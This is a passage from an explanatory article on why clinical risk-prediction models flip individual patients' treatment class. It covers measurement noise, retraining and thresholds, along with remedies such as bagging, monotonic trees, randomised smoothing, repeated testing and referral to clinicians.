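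Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) also argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that unstable individual predictions are no reason to reject a model. They built models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied them to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample changed, an average of 6% of the models trained on 400 patients disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold in this setting. With 10,000 training patients, the average was 1%.

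They then also varied the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training patients. This gave 594 ways to build a model and, with 100 training samples for each, 59,400 models at each sample size. With 400 patients, 12% of models disagreed with the majority, compared with 11% with 10,000, so more data barely reduced disagreement. The average AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93.

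Barreñada and colleagues conclude that usefulness across the population is enough to justify a model, even if an equally useful one would treat some patients differently. But their results do not show that every such disagreement does little harm. With 10,000 training patients, the central 95% of a patient's estimated risks spanned 0.39 on average, a range that extends far beyond risks close to a 10% threshold. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from real records.

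### When a flip costs more

The loss of 0.08 is correct only if A's true risk is 0.269. If 40% of patients like A actually had the event, the loss from leaving A untreated would be 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, about eight times as large.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, calculated how much poor calibration can cost a whole population. They used net benefit, which counts correct treatments and subtracts unnecessary ones, weighted by their relative harm:

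net benefit = share correctly treated − share unnecessarily treated × t/(1 − t)

In their example, 20% of patients have the disease and the threshold is also 20%. Shifting every patient's log-odds up or down by the same amount leaves the AUC at 0.75 but changes the net benefit.

| Shift in log-odds | Effect on predicted risks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | well calibrated | 0.0716 |
| +1 | too high | 0.0423 |
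| −1 | too low | 0.0413 |
| −2 | much too low | 0.0076 |

Calibration matters most around the threshold. The 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, recommends checking calibration there as well as overall.

If refitting a model changes its predictions, it is harder to assume that any one version is well calibrated. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022) measure the net benefit lost to this uncertainty. They treat each bootstrap refit as a possible version of the correct model, calculate how much net benefit the original model would lose if that refit were correct, and average the losses. This average is the expected value of perfect information, the average gain in net benefit from replacing the model's predictions with the correct risks.

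In an example with 1,000 patients from GUSTO-I, the treatment threshold was 2%, which implies that the benefit of treating a patient who would die is 49 times the harm of an unnecessary treatment. The model's net benefit was 0.0006 higher than that of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. With the correct risks, it would have been 0.0011 higher. The difference of 0.0005 is equivalent to correctly treating one more patient in every 2,000, and it is almost as large as the model's entire gain. A hospital should therefore compare the loss from instability with the benefit the model adds. In this example, the loss fell as the training sample grew.

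The threshold also has to reflect the real benefits and harms. Suppose a patient with A's data minds the side effects twice as much as the hospital assumed. H is then 2, the right threshold is 0.40, and treatment has an expected loss of 0.66. A flip to "do not treat" would help this patient. *The continuous net benefit* points out that the balance of benefit and harm differs between patients, and that doctors often use one score for several decisions. A British doctor may use QRISK, a score for cardiovascular disease, to decide on lifestyle advice, statins, blood pressure drugs and how often to monitor the patient. A patient far from the threshold for one decision can be close to the threshold for another. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* therefore recommends that researchers discuss thresholds with clinicians and patient groups before the analysis, and consider a range.

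Djulbegovic and colleagues identify a subtler mistake, counting the same event twice. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of recurrent blood clots and seriously harms 2% of the people who take it, and that a clot and a serious harm are equally bad. Treatment is then worthwhile if the risk of recurrence is above 0.02/0.80 = 2.5%. If 25% of untreated patients have a recurrence, an analyst might multiply the drug's benefit by 0.25 and get a threshold of 10%. That threshold would be right for a model that estimates the probability of having the underlying disease, but it is wrong for one that estimates the risk of recurrence, because the 25% is already part of the score. A patient with a 9% risk would then look like a borderline case, although treatment would have a net benefit equivalent to preventing 0.09 × 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.052 clots, more than twice the harm of the drug itself.

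The harm from a flipped prediction depends on the threshold as well as the patient's distance from it. For a patient whose risk is two percentage points above a threshold of 0.25, where B + H is 4 times H, a missed treatment causes an expected loss of 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 times H. Two points above a threshold of 0.02, where B + H is 50 times H, the expected loss is 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 times H, which equals the harm of one unnecessary treatment.

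When the score jumps, however, the predicted risks on either side of a flip may both be far from the threshold. The earlier one-split tree gives a risk of 0.34 at a creatinine of 1.50 and 0.18 just below it. If the drop is real, for instance because of a treatment rule, and an error changes A's recorded creatinine from 1.50 to 1.45, A loses 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 instead of 0.08. If the true risk changes smoothly, A's actual risk lies somewhere between the tree's two estimates and the loss is probably smaller. Observed outcomes on both sides of the split can help show whether the drop is real. This matters for tree models in general. In the synthetic cohort used for RISED, most of the patients whose class changed had started more than 5 percentage points from the threshold.

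### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula measures only the result of the treatment, but patients may also care how the hospital chose it. Suppose two people have the same illness and the same test results, but only one is treated because their hospitals trained their networks with different random seeds. The expected loss may be tiny, but the untreated patient could reasonably object to being treated differently for a reason that isn't medical.

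A fixed threshold applies the same rule to every patient, and a doctor can explain the rule. These advantages remain even if, as a defender of the model could argue, every threshold is somewhat arbitrary because it separates a risk of 0.249 from one of 0.251.

Riley and colleagues accept that prescribing statins above a 10% risk may reduce cardiovascular disease across the population even if individual predictions are unstable. They still want developers to aim for individual stability, because most consultations are meant to improve one person's outcome. Barreñada and colleagues want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss treatment with patients. Neither team asked patients what they thought, so it is not known how many would object or how strongly.

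Repeated flips add a practical burden. Suppose a hospital recalculates A's score every day from new blood tests, with errors that are independent from day to day. A's score falls below the threshold on 20% of days, so the recommendation has a 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% chance of changing from one day to the next, or about two changes a week. If each change is a tenth as burdensome as an unnecessary treatment, because of missed doses, new prescriptions and explanations, a week of changes adds a burden of 0.22, about three times the 0.08 at stake in the original decision.

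### A stable prediction can be wrong

A model that recommends treatment for everyone never flips a prediction, but its net benefit depends on the threshold. In Assel and colleagues' example, its net benefit is 0.111 at a threshold of 10%, not far below the well-calibrated model's 0.124. At a threshold of 20%, its net benefit is zero, compared with 0.072 for the well-calibrated model.

Real models can also be stable and wrong. In *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, a JMIR preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026) compared three types of model that predict death in hospital from MIMIC-IV, a collection of critical care records. They measured overall performance on 13,074 test patients. For 1,000 of these patients, they also changed the inputs at random and recorded whether the prediction stayed the same and whether the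 model still relied on the same inputs.

With logistic regression, more stable predictions were more often correct. XGBoost showed what Adejumobi and Adeniya call "brittle stability", meaning that wrong predictions stayed the same. In the neural network, changes in the inputs that the model relied on were not consistently associated with wrong predictions. The abstract gives no rates for these patterns, so the result suggests that XGBoost's stable predictions can be wrong but not how often.

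Some stable errors are unavoidable. If 1,000 patients each have a true 5% risk of death, about 50 of them will die. A perfectly calibrated model with a threshold of 25% would put all 1,000 in the negative class, far from the boundary, and would be "wrong" about those 50. Other stable errors are real faults. A model that lacks an important input may underestimate risk for a whole group of patients. Changing its other inputs will not reveal this, so a tester has to compare predictions with outcomes.

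Stable explanations don't guarantee well-calibrated predictions either. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined image models that adjust themselves to new data. The explanations were maps of the image regions behind each prediction, and they stayed the same in the methods with the worst calibration failures.

### The trouble with a single pass mark

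A model can pass a limit on the average flip rate, such as the 5% limit in RISED, even if its predictions for a small group of patients are very unstable. Suppose 100 borderline patients each have a flip probability of 30% and another 900 patients each have a flip probability of 0.1%. The average is (100 × 0.30 + 900 × 0.001)/1,000 = 3.1%, so the model passes, although nearly one in three borderline patients would change class.

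The average also depends on who is in the test set. Adding 1,000 healthy people whose predictions almost never flip would halve it without changing any patient's prediction.

Flip rates also don't measure how serious each flip is. The table compares two invented models on 1,000 patients, with H = 1 and B = 3. Patients not mentioned never change class.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who can flip | 200 | 5 |
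| Flip probability for each | 40% | 30% |
| Distance of true risk from threshold | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| Average flip rate | 8% | 0.15% |
| Loss per flip | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| Total expected loss | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Model 2 causes slightly more harm than model 1, even though model 2 easily meets the 5% limit and model 1 exceeds it. Predictions as far from the threshold as those in model 2 would rarely flip if the model were smooth, but they could flip if it had large jumps.

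### What to report instead

Developers can give a hospital the information it needs to judge the flips without reducing it to a pass or fail:

- the perturbation model and the decision threshold, with results for other thresholds that clinicians might use
- the number of patients whose flip probability exceeds, for example, 1%, 5% and 20%, and a plot of flip probability against predicted risk
- the same figures for retraining, using the classification instability index or Miller and Blume's eDFR
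- how many flips would withhold treatment and how many would add it
- the expected loss from the flips, next to the net benefit of the model
- calibration close to the threshold

When assessing the effect of retraining, developers can also calculate the net benefit of each refitted model. If net benefit barely varies but individual patients' predicted classes change, the model's value to the population is stable, even though some patients' treatment depends on the training sample.

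All of these results should also be available by subgroup. For example, Riley and colleagues suggest comparing refit instability between ethnic groups. Measurement noise can also affect groups unequally if one group has more patients near the threshold, as would happen if 60 of the 100 borderline patients above had kidney disease.

| | Patients | Borderline patients | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
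| Kidney disease | 120 | 60 | 15% |
| No kidney disease | 880 | 40 | 1.5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 3.1% |

The model would pass a 5% limit overall but fail it badly for patients with kidney disease. A subgroup of 120 is small, so its results need confidence intervals.

### Legal requirements and reporting guidelines

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article does not set a maximum flip rate or prescribe a test of local robustness.

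These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, postponed them. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, they will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Cobalt, another law firm, lists medical devices among these products. The rules could change again before then, because a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device regulations the main framework for such products (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

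In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, in which it recommended that manufacturers report performance in relevant subgroups and plan for changes in performance after release. Separate FDA guidance covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates, such as retraining, and the tests that each update must pass. One of those tests could limit how many patients' predicted class may change. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and neither document sets such a limit.

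*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for researchers publishing prediction models. Shortly before it appeared, Riley and colleagues wrote that it would include recommendations for reporting any assessment of a model's instability. As a reporting guideline, it does not specify how stable a model must be.

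## Making predictions more stable and handling borderline patients

A hospital has to know what causes unstable predictions before choosing a remedy. More training data reduces refit instability, and repeating a blood test reduces the noise in its result, but neither does both. The table shows both remedies for Patient A, assuming that A's log-odds stay at −1.0.

| | Flip probability from measurement noise | Classification instability index |
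|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20% | 37% |
| Four times as much training data | 20% | 26% |
| Average of two blood tests | 12% | 37% |

### More data, fewer inputs and simpler models

In real records, as in the earlier simulation, refit instability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training patients. Riley and Collins fitted an ordinary logistic regression with seven inputs to all 40,830 heart attack patients and to a random 300 of them. The average MAPE was 0.0027 with the full data and 0.03 with 300 patients, about 11 times as high. The full data contain 136 times as many patients, and the square root of 136 is about 12. Halving the instability therefore takes about four times as many patients, which a single hospital may not have.

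Penalizing the coefficients needs no extra patients, but it improves stability less than adding patients does. Riley and Collins also added 20 inputs of random noise to the seven real ones and trained on 752 patients. Forcing all 27 inputs into the model gave an average MAPE of 0.038, and a lasso penalty reduced it to 0.029. With only the seven real inputs, the lasso model had an average MAPE of 0.019. The lasso did not reliably exclude the noise inputs, and it kept different ones in different bootstrap samples. Developers who can rule out inputs on clinical grounds should do so before fitting the model.

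Stronger penalties make predictions more stable by pulling every patient's risk towards the average. A penalty that is too strong leaves a model that can't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The ridge regression in the thrombosis study, which classified every patient as positive, may be an example.

Choosing a simpler type of model also helps, but the name of the method is a poor guide to its stability. Miller and Blume's simulation included a logistic regression with squares and products of the inputs, which gave it 21 coefficients instead of 6. With 500 training patients and true risks between 0.4 and 0.5, the central 95% of its predictions spanned 0.41, compared with 0.26 for the plain logistic regression and 0.39 for a one-layer neural network with 281 parameters. The extra terms also made its predictions slightly worse, as measured by log loss.

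If a flexible model performs clearly better, Miller and Blume advise developers to weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of consistency at the threshold clinicians will use.

### Averaging several models

Averaging networks trained with different random seeds removes only the variation caused by the seed. In Miller and Blume's two-layer network with 500 training patients, changing the seed produced an interval 28% as wide as the one produced by new data. The squared widths from independent sources of variation add, so removing the seed's contribution would narrow the new-data interval by only about 4%. With 5,000 patients, the seed interval was 60% as wide, and removing its contribution would narrow the new-data interval by about 20%. Both reductions assume that the refits on new data also used new seeds.

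Bagging averages models trained on different bootstrap samples. It works well for models that change erratically from one sample to the next, such as deep decision trees. Random forests already use it. It does little for an ordinary logistic regression, because the average of the bootstrap models is close to the original model, so Patient A's refit SD would stay near 0.30.

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tried to get the benefit of bagging in a single neural network. They first trained 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then trained a final network with a penalty for differing from the bootstrap networks:

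penalty = λ × average of |log(bootstrap risk) − log(final network's risk)|

The average covers all training patients and 100 of the bootstrap networks at a time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Matijevic and Yau compared this network with a standard one on three clinical datasets. They measured how far each patient's predicted risk was from the median of the bootstrap predictions, and how often the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level.

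| Dataset | Average gap, standard | Average gap, penalised | Significant gaps, standard | Significant gaps, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUSTO-I (heart attack) | 0.059 | 0.019 | 87% | 14% |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.088 | 0.057 | 55% | 21% |
| SUPPORT (serious illness) | 0.092 | 0.071 | 58% | 40% |

The AUC was about the same for both networks. However, the penalty directly rewards closeness to the bootstrap predictions, so the method was almost bound to do well on this measure. Matijevic and Yau make the same point about bagging, which scored best. A fairer test would repeat the whole procedure on new training samples and measure how much the final predictions changed.

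Of the standard network's gaps, 87% were significant, but only about 5% should have been if it were a typical member of the bootstrap group. In simulated data, 6% were. This suggests that the standard network differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, perhaps in how it was trained, so the improvement may not be due to greater stability.

This method takes about as much computation as bagging, because both train 200 networks. Matijevic and Yau prefer their single network because it is easier to interpret. They found that the members of a bagged model relied on different inputs, with blood pressure ranking near the top in some Framingham networks and at the bottom in others. But a developer can also calculate each input's importance to the averaged prediction, so the disagreement between members is more a reason to distrust any single network's explanation than a reason to avoid bagging.

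### Removing unnecessary jumps from tree models

A monotonic constraint forces the predicted risk to move in one direction as an input rises. If a developer applies it to creatinine, the training algorithm rejects any split that would give patients with higher creatinine a lower risk. This removes narrow pockets like the one in the earlier tree, which recommended treatment only between 1.45 and 1.55 mg/dL. Jumps in the permitted direction can remain. The one-split tree with a cut at 1.50 satisfies the constraint, yet a 0.01 fall in creatinine still flips A's prediction.

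Monotonic models are also much easier to check. If risk rises with every input that can change, the lowest risk within a set of limits occurs when all those inputs are at their lower limits. Running the model on that one row proves whether any change within the limits could lower the risk enough to withdraw treatment, even if the model has thousands of trees.

The constraint reduces accuracy if the real relationship changes direction. In the intensive care records that Lengerich and colleagues studied, mortality fell once creatinine was high enough for doctors to start dialysis. A constrained model would miss that fall, so it would be less accurate for patients who receive dialysis, but it would not mistake very high creatinine for a sign of safety.

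Developers can also build measurement error into the choice of splits. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) does this for stumps, which are trees with a single split. The method divides each patient between the two sides of a split according to the measurement error, whereas ordinary training puts the patient wholly on one side. With an error SD of 0.08 mg/dL, a patient with a creatinine of 1.45 counts as 73% below a split at 1.50 and 27% above it.

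The algorithm chooses the split that best separates the outcomes after this division, then sets the risk on each side to the weighted share of patients who had the outcome. A split where many patients have similar values now separates the outcomes less cleanly, which favors splits in gaps between patients' values. However, a sum of stumps gives each input a separate effect on the score, so it can't learn, for example, that a raised creatinine matters more in older patients.

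### Adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, the developer searches for altered rows that the current model misclassifies, then adjusts the model to classify them correctly. Djilani and colleagues applied this method to neural networks and to the tabular foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL.

A foundation model offers a choice of what to adjust. The developer can change the network's weights, as in ordinary adversarial training, or leave the weights alone and change the table of example patients. Djilani and colleagues call the second approach adversarial in-context learning:

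1. Divide the example patients into five groups.
2. Use four groups as the example table, and search for altered versions of the patients in the fifth that the model misclassifies.
3. Replace the fifth group's rows with the altered versions, but keep the correct outcomes.
4. Do the same for the other groups, and repeat the whole cycle up to 20 times.

Each search starts from the original rows, so the changes do not build up over cycles. The distance limit was 0.3 in training and 0.5 in the final test. The next table gives recall on the intensive care data.

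| Model | What training changed | Recall before search (%) | Recall after search, ordinary model (%) | Recall after search, adversarially trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | weights | 73.3 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| TabPFNv2 | example table | 70.7 | 30.8 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | weights | 71.6 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| TabICL | example table | 76.2 | 30.5 | 54.7 |
| RLN | weights | 78.0 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| TabTransformer | weights | 77.3 | 46.0 | 65.2 |
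| STG | weights | 62.6 | 63.6 | 45.1 |
| TabNet | weights | 98.4 | 5.5 | 58.5 |

Changing the example table helped both foundation models far more than changing their weights. On credit data, Djilani and colleagues report that this change raised recall after the search from 9.9% to 41.2%, although their results table gives a starting value of 9.0%. Ordinary performance fell only slightly. On the intensive care data, accuracy across all patients dropped from 85.8% to 85.4% for TabPFNv2 and from 83.6% to 81.5% for TabICL.

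Conventional networks had mixed results. Adversarial training made STG, previously the most robust model, considerably worse. TabNet appears to have improved greatly, but its recall was 98.4% before the search, so it may have put nearly everyone in the positive class, which would make flips rare. On the credit data, TabNet's recall was zero after the same training.

These experiments, like the earlier searches, used deliberately harmful changes, so a hospital should take the limits from its own perturbation model and measure flip probabilities afterwards. It should also check calibration, because training on altered patient data while keeping the original outcomes can distort the predicted risks.

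### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's class with the class it gives most often when noise is added to the inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the inputs can then move before the smoothed class changes. For a clinical model with two classes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide each numeric input by its error SD, so that one unit means one SD of measurement error.
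2. Make many copies of the patient's row and add normal noise with an SD of σ to each numeric input.
3. Run the model on the copies and take the majority class.
4. Estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.

No change in the numeric inputs can then flip the smoothed prediction if its straight-line length is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal function Φ. A p of 0.5 gives a radius of zero, and a p of 0.975 gives 1.96σ.

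With σ = 1, noise flips the logistic model's prediction for Patient A 20.3% of the time, so p is 0.797 and R is Φ⁻¹(0.797) = 0.83 error SDs. This is exactly A's distance from the decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that the least robust model that could have produced a given p has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. The logistic model's boundary is also flat, so its actual robustness equals this worst case.

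For the same reason, smoothing does not make A's prediction more stable. The smoothed class is the same as the original class for every patient, and measurement error still flips A's prediction 20% of the time. Smoothing can change predictions only if the boundary bends or the score jumps. In the tree that recommends treatment only between 1.45 and 1.55 mg/dL, noise moves a patient at 1.50 out of that range 53% of the time. The smoothed model therefore predicts "do not treat" at any creatinine level, yet the guaranteed radius R for this patient is only 0.08 SDs. For models without a flat boundary, R can greatly understate the true distance.

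Estimating p by simulation reduces the guaranteed radius further, because the tester has to use a cautious lower limit for p. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, A's radius would typically be about 0.79 instead of 0.83. Patient B's true distance is 4.2, but even 100,000 copies that all agreed would guarantee only 3.8. If the vote is too close, the procedure gives no class. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on photographs, this happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

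More noise can give larger radii but blurs real differences between cases. In the same tests, accuracy was 67% with a noise SD of 0.25 and 44% with an SD of 1.00. Accuracy should fall less in a clinical table if the noise matches measurement error, which for creatinine in the invented hospital is only 0.07 of the population SD.

Cohen and colleagues also train the underlying model on noisy data so that it can classify noisy copies correctly. This would barely change the logistic model. Adding noise to a training input multiplies its coefficient by about σ²ₚ/(σ²ₚ + σ²ₑ), where σₚ is the population SD and σₑ is the SD of the added noise. With the invented SDs, the creatinine coefficient would shrink by 0.4% and the lactate coefficient by 1.7%.

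Categorical inputs need separate treatment because adding normally distributed noise cannot turn one diagnosis into another. Horváth and colleagues add noise only to the numeric inputs. For the categorical inputs, they calculate the most that a set number of wrong categories could move the score against the predicted class. They shift the score by that amount and then calculate p from the numeric noise, so the guarantee covers numeric and categorical changes together.

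Suppose the logistic model also adds 0.2 to the log-odds for a diabetes code, and has a lower intercept so that A and B, who both have the code, keep their scores. Allowing for one wrong code reduces B's margin from 0.499 to 0.299 and B's radius from 4.2 to 2.5 SDs. A gets no guarantee, because removing the code is enough to flip A's prediction.

Stumps also make sampling unnecessary. Horváth and colleagues group the stumps by input, calculate how likely each group's possible outputs are under the noise, and combine the groups to get p exactly. Their program took about 1.2 seconds for around 2,000 images and more than 500 stumps. On established benchmarks, they report up to four times as many correct predictions with a guarantee as earlier methods achieved. The calculation requires independent errors, so it would not suit blood tests whose errors are strongly correlated.

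### The borderline band

Some patients will remain close to the threshold whatever the developers do. The hospital can identify them by setting a maximum acceptable flip probability, here 5%. In the logistic model, the flip probability is Φ(−m/s), which exceeds 5% when the margin m is less than 1.645 × s. With s = 0.119, this limit is 0.195. The borderline band around the threshold of −1.099 runs from −1.294 to −0.903 in log-odds, or from about 0.215 to 0.288 in risk. The band includes Patient A, at 0.269, but not Patient B, at 0.354.

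With the earlier density of 0.25 at the threshold, the band contains 0.25 × 0.39 = 9.8% of patients. These 98 patients in every 1,000 account for about 22 of the 24 expected flips. The next table shows how the band's width depends on the source and size of the variation. The patient numbers are based on a constant density across each band, so they are rough for the wider bands.

| Source of variation | SD of log-odds | Borderline risks | Patients per 1,000 |
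|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise, average of two tests | 0.084 | 0.225 to 0.277 | 69 |
| Measurement noise, one test | 0.119 | 0.215 to 0.288 | 98 |
| Measurement noise, lactate SD of 0.55 | 0.282 | 0.173 to 0.347 | 232 |
| Retraining | 0.300 | 0.169 to 0.353 | 247 |

A band of scores works poorly for models whose scores jump, so for these the hospital should calculate each patient's own flip probability. As an alternative, Calzavara and colleagues in *Beyond Robustness* analyse a set of trees in advance to find regions where no permitted change to the inputs can flip the prediction, and the model withholds its prediction everywhere else. The analysis can limit how much each input may change, with a limit of zero for age, for example. It finds only part of the stable region, so the model will also withhold some stable predictions.

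Moving the threshold only moves the band. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.20 would cut A's flip probability to less than 0.1%, but the band would then cover risks between about 0.171 and 0.233, so a patient at 0.21 would become borderline. The number of borderline patients would fall only if fewer patients had risks near the new threshold than near the old one. If 0.25 reflects the real benefits and harms of treatment, patients with risks between 0.20 and 0.25 would receive a treatment that does them more harm than good on average.

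### Repeating the test

Averaging two independent measurements of both creatinine and lactate reduces the SD of the log-odds from 0.119 to 0.084. If A's usual levels are 1.5 mg/dL and 2.0 mmol/L, the flip probability falls from 20% to 12%. Four measurements of each would reduce it to about 5%. If the hospital can repeat only one test, repeating lactate helps more because it contributes more noise to the score. A second lactate alone reduces the flip probability to 15%, compared with 18% for a second creatinine.

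Averaging works fully only if the errors are independent. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the samples were taken only minutes apart, A's flip probability would be 17% instead of 12%. But if the samples are too far apart, the patient's condition may have changed. Averaging also would not reduce a bias in the analyser.

The hospital should also average the two results instead of replacing the first with the second, and it should retest patients on both sides of the threshold. If it retested only patients just above the threshold, noise would move some of them out of treatment, but no patients below the threshold could move into treatment.

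A more accurate test can be better than repeating the same one. *GCOA-Net*, a paper on a model for classifying breast cancers, proposes sending borderline cases for confirmatory tests such as targeted gene panels, but it doesn't report results for this approach.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping an alert

A hospital that recalculates risk every day can keep an alert from repeatedly switching on and off by using a lower threshold for stopping it than for starting it. Suppose the alert starts at a risk of 0.25 and stops only below 0.215, the lower edge of the borderline band. A's risk falls below 0.215 on only about 0.65% of days, so A's alert changes about once every 11 weeks. With a single threshold, it had a 32% chance of changing from one day to the next.

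The gap between the two thresholds helps much less if the patient's usual risk lies inside it. For a patient whose usual risk is 0.23, the daily chance that the alert changes falls only from 29% to 20%, and the alert is on for 43% of days instead of 18%. Inside the gap, the alert also depends on the patient's history, so two patients with the same results today can get different recommendations. The hospital would have to explain this to clinicians, who might otherwise mistake it for a fault.

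### Referring borderline patients to a clinician

A model can also defer, leaving the decision to a clinician. Studies usually test this by removing the model's least certain predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* reports such a test on breast cancer data, and *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports one for a genetic disease classifier. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* used images of the digestive tract, so it is less relevant to tabular models, but it shows how large the workload from deferral can become.

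The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies. They show how many deferred patients a clinician would have to see for each wrong prediction among them, when the model chooses whom to defer and when the choice is random.

| Task | Share deferred | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, cases kept | Patients seen per error | Patients seen per error, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
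| Breast cancer | 30% | 78.7% | 88.6% | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Genetic disease | 30% | 93.3% | at least 95% | at most 9.5 | 15 |
| Endoscopy | 75% | 68.3% | 85.2% | 2.7 | 3.2 |

In the breast cancer data, deferring the cases the model selected was about twice as efficient as deferring cases at random. In the endoscopy data it was only slightly better than random, because sending any three-quarters of cases to an expert catches most errors. Even among the cases it didn't defer, the endoscopy model detected only 61% of the abnormal ones. Whether deferred patients benefit depends on how well clinicians decide, which accuracy on the remaining cases doesn't measure.

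The breast cancer study ranked cases by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, entropy is highest at a risk of 0.5, regardless of the decision threshold. In the invented hospital, this rule would refer Patient B before Patient A because B's risk of 0.354 is closer to 0.5 than A's risk of 0.269, even though A's predicted class is far less stable. A hospital that wants to refer unstable predictions should rank patients by flip probability.

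It should also compare the workload with the likely benefit. In the invented hospital, the flips from measurement noise together do about as much harm as 1.3 unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients. If clinicians reviewed the 98 borderline patients and only corrected those flips, the reviews would be worthwhile only if the burden of each was less than about a seventy-fifth (1.3/98) of the harm of one unnecessary treatment. With the larger lactate error, clinicians would have 232 patients to review.

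Referral is easier to justify when the clinician has information the model lacks, such as examination findings or the trend in earlier results. The patient's preferences can also settle a decision as close as A's.
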